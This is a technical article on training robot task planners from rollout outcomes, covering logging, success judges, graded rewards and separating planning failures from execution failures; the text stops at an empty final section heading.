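# Training robot task planners on execution outcomes and rewards

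## What a robot task planner is and how the training loop works

A robot task planner is the part of a robot system that chooses the steps toward a goal and puts them in order. It does not move the arm. For the request "clear the table" it produces steps such as "pick up the cup", and a separate part, the controller, turns each step into motion. The steps that the robot can carry out on command are its skills. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, describe the same division more formally: a high-level policy takes the task and the current observation and outputs a subtask, plan or goal, and a low-level policy picks actions to suit. ("Policy" is the field's word for any rule or model that maps what a robot observes to what it does next.)

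Most robot learning starts from human demonstrations, which are expensive. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* that every recorded motion has to be physically possible for a particular robot body, and that any failure may damage hardware or surroundings. A robot at work already produces records of its own attempts, which developers can turn into training data for the next version of the planner.

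### Clearing a table

Take a household robot with one gripper. On the table stand a cup and a used paper napkin, and a sponge lies by the sink. A workable plan, leaving out the driving between places, is:

1. Open the dishwasher.
2. Pick up the cup from the table.
3. Place the cup in the dishwasher.
4. Pick up the napkin from the table.
5. Place the napkin in the bin.
6. Pick up the sponge from the sink.
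7. Wipe the table.

The order of the steps matters. A robot that picks up the cup first arrives at a closed dishwasher with no free hand to open it. This is a planning failure, because the task gets stuck even if every skill works perfectly. If the robot follows the list above but the cup slips out of the gripper at step 2, that is an execution failure, because the robot chose the right step but failed to carry it out.

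In *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a typical sequence for fetching beer is to move to the refrigerator, open it, pick up the bottles, move to the coffee table, place them there, then go back and close the refrigerator. At each call, the planner receives the goal, the earlier steps and their results, the current camera images and the robot's state. It returns a sketch of all the remaining steps, but the robot executes only the first before the planner runs again, so the plan can change after each step.

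### Three kinds of planner

The oldest kind of planner searches over symbolic actions. Developers describe the world in true-or-false statements ("the gripper holds the cup") and each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, the statements it makes true or false. They usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). An off-the-shelf program such as Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal (*UniDomain*, 2025). For example, *UniPlan* (2026) defines a "put in bin" action that would work for the napkin. It requires that the robot hold the object and that the target be a bin, and afterwards the object is in the bin and the hand is free. Such plans are correct only relative to the descriptions. The basic "wipe table" action in *UniPlan* requires a held object suitable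 for wiping and a table not yet wiped, but not an empty table. With that definition and a carelessly written goal, a planner could produce a valid plan in which the robot wipes around the cup.

Language-model planners write the steps in words. They need no hand-written rules, but their suggestions may not fit the actual room. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI*, describe a model that, when told to clean a room, proposes fetching the vacuum cleaner without checking that there is one. A common remedy is to restrict the model to a fixed list of skills. *ActOR* (2026), a system for humanoid robots in operating rooms, does this and attaches a success condition to most skills, so that "place" counts as done only if the object is within the bounds of its destination at release. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*,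 show how far a planner can get with prompting alone. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write one subtask at a time for a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and text into robot motion, while a small monitor model checked whether each subtask was finished. The system completed 79.13% of 800 simulated episodes on tasks that depend on memory. A reference system whose controller received the correct subgoals from the simulator reached 84.08%. The two systems differ in more than their planners, and Chen and colleagues have not sorted their failures by cause, but a better planner may not have much left to gain on that benchmark. Nobody had trained Astra on the outcomes of its plans there, so a planner trained on outcomes has to beat this kind of baseline to justify the extra work.

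The third kind proposes subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a little later. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats this as image editing, where a model takes the current camera frame and the instruction and produces a picture of the target state. Pictures can carry detail that words leave out. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, note that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. In their system, one model writes the next subtask and another generates images of it. However, a picture can show a state the controller has no way of reaching. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, designed their training loop to address this mismatch. A planner trained only on human demonstrations gets no information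 about what its own controller can do, and execution outcomes supply that information.

### Once through the loop

For the table-clearing robot, one round goes like this.

1. Plan: the current planner receives the request and a camera image and writes the steps.
2. Execute: the controller carries them out.
3. Record: the robot's software stores what the planner received, what it produced and what happened. One such attempt, from start to end, is a rollout.
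4. Label: a success judge (a person, a sensor check or another model) marks the rollout as a success or a failure.
5. Build training examples: a script converts the stored rollouts into pairs of input and desired output.
6. Retrain: developers train the planner on these pairs, often mixed with older data.
7. Redeploy: the new planner goes onto the robot, and the next round begins.

Step 5 is easiest to understand from a single log entry. Suppose the planner chooses one step at a time, the dishwasher is already open, and the rollout ends with a clean table.

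| Field | Log entry | Role in the training example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clear the table" | input |
| Steps so far | "Open the dishwasher": complete | input |
| Camera image | cup and napkin on the table | input |
| Planner's output | "Pick up the cup from the table" | desired output |
| Result of the step | complete, 14 seconds | left out |
| Outcome label of the rollout | success | decides whether the example exists |

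In filtered self-training, the simplest version of the training loop, the outcome label only determines whether an input-output pair enters the training set, and is never given to the model. A successful rollout with seven decisions gives seven examples if the planner makes one decision at a time, or one example with a seven-line answer if it writes the whole plan at once. A failed rollout gives no examples.

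The script can also rewrite the input. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated kitchen robot that often stalled halfway through long tasks. They had a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, name the next step while the robot worked. For training, they kept the successful rollouts and replaced the step-by-step hints with the original task instruction, so that the robot's model learned to do the tasks without hints. That model produces motion and is not a task planner, but the relabelling does not depend on this. A developer could remove a person's hints from a planner's log in the same way.

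Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on a planner, but without a robot, in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. A small language model attempted 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, a validator rejected the invalid plans, and the valid ones became training data. After five rounds, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled in two domains and grown fivefold in the third. The model was tested on the same puzzles it had practised on, so part of the gain comes from familiarity with them. A household robot has no exact validator and gets far fewer attempts. In the physical experiments of *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which concern robot motion, each round had 20 episodes per task, and a person reset the scene and supplied the success label for every episode.

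### Supervised and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, every training input comes with a reference answer, and training makes that answer more probable. Write *x* for the situation, *y* for a plan, and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model, with parameters θ, produces *y* in situation *x*. With *y*\* as the reference answer, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

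Reinforcement learning has no reference answer. The model produces a plan of its own, the robot executes it, and a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) comes back. Training maximises the expected reward *J*, and the basic method, a policy gradient, follows

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two in this form. The second formula raises the probability of each attempted plan in proportion to its reward.

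Suppose the robot tries to clear the table ten times, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds four times. The six failures add nothing to the policy-gradient average because their terms are multiplied by zero. The update therefore pushes the model toward the four successful plans, in the same direction as supervised training on those plans. Only the size of the push differs, because the policy gradient divides by ten and supervised training divides by four. Corrêa and colleagues prove the general result that, with pass/fail rewards, supervised training on valid plans moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method. If the data also includes plans from earlier versions of the model, the two directions match only when the plans are weighted to correct for which version produced them. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement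 Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that training on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse.

"Supervised" describes only how the model is updated. If rewards determine which plans the model copies, the training loop as a whole optimises those rewards, even when nobody has written down a reward function. It therefore also has the problems of reinforcement learning.

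The equivalence no longer holds when failures carry negative rewards. Training then pushes the probability of a failed plan toward zero, so its logarithm falls without limit and the objective can keep growing. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that filtered training is stable because the objective has an upper bound without the negative examples, but the model then learns nothing from the six failed attempts.

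Developers often prefer supervised updates partly because they are more stable. Grislain and colleagues add that policy gradients are very noisy for planners that generate images through many small denoising steps, and that training a planner and a controller together is already unstable. Supervised updates also make it easier to reuse old data, whereas standard policy-gradient methods need fresh rollouts from the current model, which take hours on a physical robot. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a large VLA on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. They chose a supervised update partly so that they could learn from demonstrations, human corrections and rollouts of older versions all at once. They also note that models that generate motion by flow matching, a relative of the denoising approach, do not readily provide the log-probability that the policy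 gradient needs. This last argument does not apply to language-model planners, because they assign a probability to every word they write. The case for supervised updates is probably weaker for these planners, since it depends on stability and data reuse alone.

### Retraining and replanning

A robot can also recover from a failure without learning from it. If the cup slips and lands on the floor, the controller may retry the grasp, or the planner may run again and insert "pick up the cup from the floor". Neither changes the model's parameters, so the planner will be the same the next time the cup slips. Retraining changes the parameters and so affects every later task.

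Liu and colleagues combine replanning and retraining in one system. On four simulated household tasks, success fell from 65% to 40% when they switched off replanning and left only retries. Separately, they retrained the skills on logged successes, and success on a physical robot rose from 32.5% to 57.5% over two updates, with ten trials for each of four tasks. The planner was the same prompted model throughout, so neither result is evidence about retraining a planner. Grislain and colleagues retrained a planner together with its controller in simulation. When their system fails to complete a plan, the planner produces an entirely new one. Retraining steers the planner toward subgoals that the controller can reach, which presumably leaves fewer failures for replanning to repair.

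Hints that lower a robot's success rate at run time can still produce useful training data. When the VLM named steps during the test, the success rate of Tao and colleagues' robot fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. The hints rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the robot failed on its own, so they must have caused failures in a larger number that it would have completed. After training on the successful hinted episodes, the robot reached 56.8% without hints, and 59.3% when the hints in the training data had come from a model that read the simulator's state. Training probably helped because the failed episodes had been filtered out.

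*FISRF* (2026) falls in between. After each attempt, a language model writes a comment on what went wrong, and the planner receives the stored comments on later attempts. The benefit lasts beyond a single attempt, but the parameters never change, and deleting the comments removes the benefit.

Replanning can also put mistaken steps into the training data. Suppose the robot picks up the cup, finds the dishwasher closed, puts the cup down, opens the door and finishes the job. The attempt is labelled a "success", so the mistaken first step enters the training set with the rest. This is a mild case of the first main risk, learning from wrong or lucky outcomes. A success judge may pass a failed attempt, or a poor plan may happen to work, and the next planner learns to copy it either way. The second main risk is that the loop optimises a proxy, a score that stands in for the result people want,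 and the score may not match that result. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), for example, success estimated inside a learned model of the world did not directly track performance on the real robot.

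## Recording outcomes and assigning rewards

Both risks depend on what the robot's software records about an attempt, and on who or what decides whether the attempt worked. The log entry in the table-clearing example held only enough information to build one training example. Checking the label later, or finding out why the robot failed, requires a more detailed record.

### What belongs in the log

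| Field | What developers cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Instruction, in its exact words | judge the rollout at all |
| Observations at each decision | rebuild the input that the planner had when it chose |
| Plan, with every later revision | separate the original steps from replanned ones |
| Skill calls, with parameters and results | find the step at which the task went wrong |
| Start and end time of each step | compare two plans that both worked |
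| Human interventions | tell the robot's own success from a rescue |
| Final state, after the robot has let go | check the outcome label |
| Reason for stopping | tell a finished failure from a run that someone cut short |
| Versions of planner and controller | find out which model wrote the plan, and which one executed it |

Developers need to know which version of the planner produced a plan so they can weight the plan when they reuse it. They also need the controller's version, because a plan that failed with an older controller might work with a newer one.

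Most public robot datasets record motion and contain no plans. The assembly system in *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) comes closer to what a planner needs for training, because it stores every skill call with its parameters, its sensor readings and a check of the conditions before and after. The field logs in *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) also record why the robot was stuck, along with its operating mode and the outcome of each operation. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) keeps failed attempts with explicit labels but handles corrupted recordings separately, since developers can't learn anything about the plan from a broken camera file.

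*Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) shows how gaps in a log limit its use. The paper's dataset contains 3,118 labelled rollouts of seven motion models on 12 tabletop tasks, with camera views, joint positions, actions and the exact model version. It does not include the objects' starting positions, so nobody can look up whether failures cluster around certain positions. Successful recordings were cut at completion, while failures ran until the operator stopped them, so the "done" marker at the end of a failure only means that a person pressed stop. A success judge trained on the raw recordings could therefore learn to recognize failures by their long, idle endings rather than by what happened in the task.

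Recording and checking the final state of each attempt is especially important. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system that tracks which rollouts went into which model version, includes a model-based reviewer. On 500 rollouts, the reviewer's verdicts matched the experts' in 96% of cases, but in only 89% without the final observation and the special attention to the end of the attempt. Leaving out the smaller fields saves little storage, since the structured records took 68 KiB per rollout, compared with 72.6 MiB for the raw recordings.

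*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat et al., 2026) proposes storing both the action the model chose and the action the robot executed, because a safety layer may change the command. A planner's log should also record both the chosen and the executed step when someone intervenes. If an operator replaces "pick up the cup" with "open the dishwasher" and the log holds only the executed step, the operator's good decision goes into the training data as the planner's.

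### Simulator state and sensor checks

In simulation, the success judge is usually a short hand-written program that reads the positions of objects directly. Once the program is written, each verdict takes almost no effort or computation, but it can be wrong if the program's conditions differ from the instruction.

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three benchmarks. A language model compared each instruction with the checker's code, looked for situations where the two would disagree, and built them in the simulator. A separate VLM then judged the rendered images without seeing the code. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty produced false successes, where the checker passed an attempt that did not fulfil the instruction. The other 21 caused the checker to reject attempts that did fulfil it.

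A frequent cause of false successes was that the checker relied on the command sent to the gripper and did not check whether the fingers had opened. In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The checker passed an attempt as soon as the "open" command was sent, while the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. In another benchmark, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as being inside it.

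When Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored the same rollouts of published motion models, at most 9.1% of any model's verdicts changed, and the rankings stayed the same. The errors matter more for filtered self-training, which uses only the rollouts that the checker accepted, because up to 12.5% of those were false successes. The errors were also concentrated in particular tasks. In a bell-pressing task, one model lost all its credited successes because its gripper always stopped above the bell.

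A physical robot has sensors but no list of true object positions. *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark for controlling many robot arms, counts a grasp as failed when the gripper closes on a width that does not match the object. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) requires the object in its grasping task to rise more than 5 cm and end within 7 cm of the target, after which the contact force on the hand must fall below 0.1 newtons. The force condition would have detected the failure with the mouse above the stand.

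Such checks run quickly and take little compute, but each measures only a small part of the scene. A gripper that has closed to the width of a cup may be holding a jar of the same width, and no reading from the gripper shows whether the table is clean. Somebody also has to choose the conditions and thresholds for every skill.

### Human raters

Developers usually check the other judges against people. In Selvaraj and colleagues' setup, one operator supervised three robot stations and labelled each rollout as successful, suboptimal or failed. People who have only the video do worse than an operator in the room, who can look at the table from another side. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a person who labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets could not clearly decide on 65 of them.

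Labeling by hand is also slow. In *RoboLineage*, reviewing 30 rollouts took 59 minutes, or about two minutes each, although this included marking the phases of the task and explaining failures. The human annotators agreed on the outcome of 97% of the 500 rollouts before settling on a consensus. Even people therefore normally disagree on a few percent of outcomes, and a log with only one rater's labels gives no way to measure this disagreement.

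### Vision-language models as judges

A VLM judge uses the instruction and some frames of the recording to judge whether the task succeeded. It needs no new code for each task and can be very cheap. Chen estimates that computing costs $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts for RoboJev, an open model built for this job, excluding the cost of handling the video. *RoboLineage*'s review, which also locates failures and writes summaries, cost $11.60 for 30 rollouts.

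Plain accuracy is a misleading measure for these judges, because a judge that always answers "failure" looks good on a dataset full of failures. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes judged success}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures judged failure}}{\text{all failures}}\right)$$

A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a similar case, RoboFAC-7B, a failure detector with a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample, it recognised all 30 failures but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

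The benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation, and uses each source's labels. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and most of the rest were staged by people or constructed from existing recordings. The researchers tested 13 detectors: six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work in general, and five built to detect robot failures. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Each of the five failure detectors scored below the general model it was fine-tuned from, though two did so only slightly.

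The detectors' scores depend heavily on the kind of outcome they assess. They do well when the outcome depends on which object moved where, and one reached 0.95 on a set of tabletop tasks. Their accuracy is close to chance for outcomes that depend on physical contact, such as whether a peg sits fully in its hole, and none exceeded 0.60 on contact-rich assembly. Four of the sources include force or sound recordings, which might help in these cases, but the detectors received only images and the instruction.

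Navasardyan and colleagues also describe a bias toward answering "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. In the reasoning of one strong open model, Gemma-4-31B, they found that it often identified the uncertain detail but still labelled the attempt a success. In one recording, an apple falls on the way to a bowl and never reappears, yet the model's reasoning describes it as clearly inside the bowl. Wrong verdicts had longer reasoning traces than correct ones. This evidence is weaker than the scores because it comes from an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors, and two of the specialist models have the opposite bias, labelling almost every attempt a failure. Still, Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled only 40% of the attempts in the one source that consists entirely of failures.

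In filtered self-training, accepting a failure is worse than rejecting a success, because the planner then learns to copy the failure, whereas rejecting a success wastes some data. The number of failures accepted also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Selvaraj and colleagues' models fully succeeded in 23% of rollouts. If the rest count as failures and a judge correctly labels about 77% of each class, then out of 100 rollouts it accepts about 18 successes and 18 failures, so half of the resulting training set is mislabeled.

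Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome helps the judge a little. A model marks this region without knowing the label, and the judge sees only the crop. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's mean by 2.3 points, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. The score rose by almost 11 points on one simulated source but fell on three other sources, and it stayed below 0.60 on contact-rich assembly.

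Newer models have come out since FailBench tested its panel. Chen tested three of them, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with four frames per attempt. On 268 rollouts from Selvaraj and colleagues' robots, they reached balanced accuracies of 92–93%. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 0.71 on FailBench's sample from the same source, so judges have probably improved, although the two samples and the camera views differ. On 459 rollouts from eight other settings, the same three models reached 74–79%. RoboJev, which Chen had fine-tuned partly on recordings of the first robot type, scored 95.2% on the first set of rollouts and 78.2% on the second, where it did slightly worse than the model it was fine-tuned from. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do on a new robot, and developers need to test the judge on a hand-labelled sample of their own rollouts.

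They can also give the judge better evidence. In *RoboLineage*'s tests, a VLM that reviewed the video directly judged 78.4% of the outcomes correctly. With the same model, the full system reached 96% by marking key moments during the attempt and assembling evidence about how it ended. That figure is plain accuracy on robots the system had been configured for, so it is not comparable with FailBench's figures.

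FailBench excludes planning failures, so its results apply to judging a single step, such as whether the cup is now in the dishwasher. They don't show whether a judge would notice that the robot picked up the cup before opening the door.

### From pass or fail to graded rewards

A pass/fail label gives the same value to a plan that almost worked and one that never got started. It also cannot separate two plans that both worked. Suppose the robot clears the table three times, with invented numbers:

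| Rollout | Pass/fail | Steps completed | Progress (1–5) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the plan | 1 | 7 of 7 | 5 | 3 min |
| B: picks up the cup, puts it down to open the dishwasher, then carries on | 1 | 9 of 9 | 5 | 4 min |
| C: never gets hold of the napkin, does the rest | 0 | 5 of 7 | 3 or 4 | stopped at 5 min |

Step success and progress scores both give partial credit to C, whose plan was fine. Neither reveals the planning mistake in B, because all nine of its steps worked and the table ended up clean. Only the time and the number of steps show the detour. Time is noisy, though, since a slow grasp makes a good plan look bad. Times are also comparable only if every recording ends by the same rule.

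*RoboTeam* reports the number of tasks completed within 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours separately from the share of steps in which any attempt went wrong, even if a retry later succeeded. A system that drops every object once and then recovers therefore gets a perfect completion score but a very high step error rate.

People can also grade successful runs. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted them into high, medium and low quality, treating repeated drops or collisions as signs of low quality. The training reward for each grade is a matter of convention. In the data released by Selvaraj and colleagues, the 106 suboptimal rollouts have a reward of zero, the same as failures, although the robot reached the goal.

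For progress scores, the most developed example is the work of Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, who trained VLMs to score whole rollouts on a five-level rubric:

1. No change that is relevant to the goal.
2. A small but insufficient change toward it.
3. Good progress, with major or multiple requirements unmet.
4. The right result except for one minor requirement.
5. All requirements satisfied.

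Rollout C gets a 4 if the napkin counts as minor and a 3 otherwise, so the rubric still leaves room for judgement.

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create examples of failure. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. A VLM filtered the results, and people verified every example in the test set of 2,831 rollouts. On the benchmark, the smaller of the two models had a mean error of 0.845 levels with the created failures and 1.450 without them.

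The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665 levels. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained on robot data, had an error of 0.906. On FailBench, however, RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, lower than the 0.68 of the general model it was built on. The results probably differ because most of RoboReward's test set comes from the same procedure as its training data. Its lead over the underlying model was much smaller on the part of its own benchmark with natural failures than on the rest.

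Lee and colleagues then used the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on a physical arm. This trained a motion policy and no planner.

| Reward used in training | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human, pass/fail | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, 1–5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1–5 | 10% | 45% |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 80% and 90% is two trials. The human's rewards of 0 or 1 worked better than five-level scores from a less accurate judge. In simulation, however, learning was faster with a VLM trained to predict progress than with one trained to predict only success. Finer scores seem to help when the judge is a learned model, but they do not make up for wrong judgments.

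Schaffer and colleagues suggest a way to get a graded score without a separate judge. Their method would use the robot model's own visual features to compare the final camera image with stored images of successful endings. The score would be the lowest similarity over a short window, so that a momentary match does not count. They have not yet trained a robot with this method.

A VLM's scores can also change when only the wording of the instruction changes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for 2,390 real-robot recordings in 21,673 ways, discarding any rewording that changed the meaning. They counted how often a model gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). GPT-5.1 did this on 15% of recordings when the rewordings used synonyms. When the rewordings turned an action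 into a description of the goal, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 did it on 30% of recordings and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61%, while the two RoboReward models did it on only 9% and 11%. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more consistent.

Jeung and colleagues had 11 models pick the best of 20 recordings, and the models that contradicted themselves more often tended to pick worse ones (a correlation of 0.88 between the contradiction rate and the progress lost). A consistent model can still be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the more consistent general models, but its average error was about one full level.

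This problem is probably worse for planners than for controllers, because a language-model planner may write the text that the judge reads. "Put the cup in the dishwasher" and "the cup should be in the dishwasher" could earn different scores for the same recording, and training might then favour the higher-scoring wording. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, averaging the scores over several rewordings reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them, and it multiplies the number of queries. Training a small VLM on labelled recordings, with a penalty for scores that vary between rewordings, cut its contradiction rate from 20% to under 6% on the hardest kind of rewording. If the planner chooses from a fixed list of skills, a simpler option is to give the judge one tested wording per skill.

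## Telling a bad plan from a failed execution

Even a correct outcome label covers the whole attempt, and the planner controls only part of it. Take a shorter version of the table-clearing plan, with five steps: open the dishwasher, pick up the cup, place it in the dishwasher, pick up the napkin, place it in the bin. Suppose the steps and their order are right, the controller completes each step 90% of the time, and any slip ends the attempt. The plan then succeeds with probability

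$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so 41% of its rollouts look like evidence against a good plan.

If half of a planner's plans are correct in this way and the other half can never work, about 29% of the failed rollouts contain a correct plan (0.41 out of every 1.41 failures). Filtered self-training only discards these examples, but a method that gives failures negative rewards would train the planner away from correct plans. The label also depends on factors outside the planner's control. If the controller may retry each step once, and retries work as often as first attempts, the same plan succeeds 95% of the time. Longer plans also fail more often. Adding two steps for the sponge, with no retries, lowers the success rate to 48%, although the longer plan leaves the table cleaner. And if the napkin slips at step 4, the three correct choices before it get the same "failure" label.

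### How often the planner is to blame

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a simulated household robot that uses a prompted language model to pick subtasks and a VLA to carry them out. The VLA completed 80% of single-skill tasks, but the system completed only 19% of tasks with 2 to 15 subtasks. That drop alone is not evidence against the planner, because at 80% per step, a flawless seven-step plan would succeed about 21% of the time.

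Wang and colleagues examined all 81 failures in 100 episodes. They ignored errors the robot recovered from within three replanning attempts and attributed each failure to the earliest uncorrected error. If the robot never picked up an object, for example, they attributed the failure to the grasp, not to the later attempt to place the object. Task planning caused 21% of the failures, navigation and the robot's position in front of the object caused 26%, and manipulation caused 53%. Whole-task labels would therefore have given a planner a misleading training signal in about four in five failures.

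Determining whether the plan or its execution caused each failure took three passes by a coding model, a human check and full access to the simulator's state. Even then, all three reviewers agreed on only 26 of 30 sampled failures. Reviewers have less information when the failure happens on a physical robot.

### Checking each step

Developers can assign blame in four main ways.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
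|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level checks | conditions before and after each step, plus the measured state | first step whose conditions do not hold | passes a plan that uses the wrong object correctly |
| Repeated attempts | several rollouts that share a step or a plan | success rate of the shared part | cannot separate a bad plan from a skill that never works |
| Value estimate | current images and instruction | predicted chance of success over time | drops late, or because the scene looks unfamiliar |
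| Explanation by a VLM | images and the text of the plan or step | verdict with a reason | misdescribes the image, then reasons from the wrong description |

A step-level check tests whether a step's preconditions hold before the robot moves and whether its effects occurred afterwards. If every earlier step worked but the robot arrives at a closed dishwasher, a precondition of "place the cup in the dishwasher" is false, so the plan is at fault. If the preconditions held but the step had no effect, the execution is at fault. If every step had its intended effect but the table is still not clear, the plan left something out or aimed at the wrong goal.

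*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), an early system of this kind, used only the effects of the robot's actions. It turned images, sound and the robot's state into text, and GPT-4 judged after the fact whether each subgoal had been reached. At the first subgoal judged not reached, the system looked for an execution failure. If all were judged reached, it looked for a mistake in the plan. In simulation, human raters accepted 88% of its explanations for execution failures and 84% for planning failures. On 30 real recordings, the figures were 69% and 79%. Every recording was of a failure, so the test did not measure how often the system would find fault with a successful run.

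Checking only effects can misclassify a failure. In one of REFLECT's examples, the robot fails to pick up an egg because the fridge is closed. The system treats the failed subgoal as an execution failure, but if the plan never included opening the fridge, this is a planning failure. A precondition check would have shown that. The opposite mistake is to call a step "missing" because it had no effect. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by counting an action as missing only if the robot never attempted it, which requires a log of attempted steps as well as completed ones.

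The rules can be simple. Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics*, used two or three per skill, such as that a robot cannot grasp an object while its gripper is full. They also describe a planning error that such rules miss. To plug in a charger, their robot has to hold it by the plug. If the plan only contains "grasp the charger" and the robot takes hold of another part, the grasp looks like a success and the next step fails. A step-level check then attributes the failure to the plugging step, although the mistake was the imprecise grasp instruction. To address this, they have a language model write the expected outcome of every step in advance.

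A plan can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The planner in *OntoPlan* (2026) failed 17 of 150 tasks, and none of the plans it returned broke a precondition. In 13 of the 17, it had matched a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place. Checking for software errors also misses many failures. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), misplaced objects made up 49% of failures, and in 93% of those cases the robot's program finished without an error.

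### Repeated attempts and value estimates

If the same plan sometimes works, its failures probably come from execution. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, apply this reasoning to grasps. They fix a grasp *g*, run the rest of the task *K* times with small variations, and compute the success rate

$$\hat{q}(g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}\{\text{attempt } k \text{ succeeds}\}$$

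They blame a failure on the motion after the grasp when the rate is high, and on the grasp itself when the rate is low and the object slipped or fell. They give a separate label to grasps on the wrong part of the object, and discard ambiguous cases or give them soft labels. A model trained on these labels then estimates how much each cause contributed to a new failure.

Their "planning" is the motion after the grasp, not the choice of steps, but the results show that training the wrong part can lower performance. On eight simulated tasks, their VLA started at an average success rate of 52.5%. Changing only the motion policy lowered it to 27.3%, and changing only the choice of grasps lowered it to 6.6%, probably in part because the motion policy then faced grasps it had not trained on. Changing both raised the rate to 58.1% without blame assignment and 72.0% with it. A planner and its controller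 depend on each other in a similar way, so training the wrong one would likely lower performance too, though perhaps by a different amount.

For a task planner, the developer would run the same plan repeatedly. The correct five-step plan fails five times in a row only about 1% of the time, so five straight failures are good evidence of more than bad luck. But the cause could be either a bad plan or a skill that never works. Running the suspect step on its own from a good starting position is more informative. A skill that works 90% of the time will fail every try in only one in 100,000 sets of five tries.

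A planner sometimes makes several attempts within a single rollout. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which concerns software agents rather than robots, blames the planner if it keeps issuing the same command despite errors, and the executor if the planner tries valid alternatives and they all fail. The rule should be less strict for robots, because repeating a command can be sensible. If a cup slips, the planner can reasonably issue "pick up the cup" a second time, but it may be at fault if it issues the same command a sixth time.

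A value estimate is a learned prediction of how likely the task is to succeed from the current moment. For the five-step plan, a perfect estimate would start at 0.59, rise to 0.81 before step 4 and fall to zero if the napkin dropped out of reach. If the estimate falls while the arm is moving, that suggests bad execution, whereas a fall right after the planner chooses a step, before the arm moves, suggests a bad choice. However, an estimate trained on one controller's rollouts will also be low for correct steps that this controller performs badly. Amin and colleagues' *π\*0.6* uses this kind of value function to train a motion model rather than a planner. Related failure detectors compute a score from a motion model's internal activations. Navasardyan and colleagues note that such scores become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions.

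### Explanations from vision-language models

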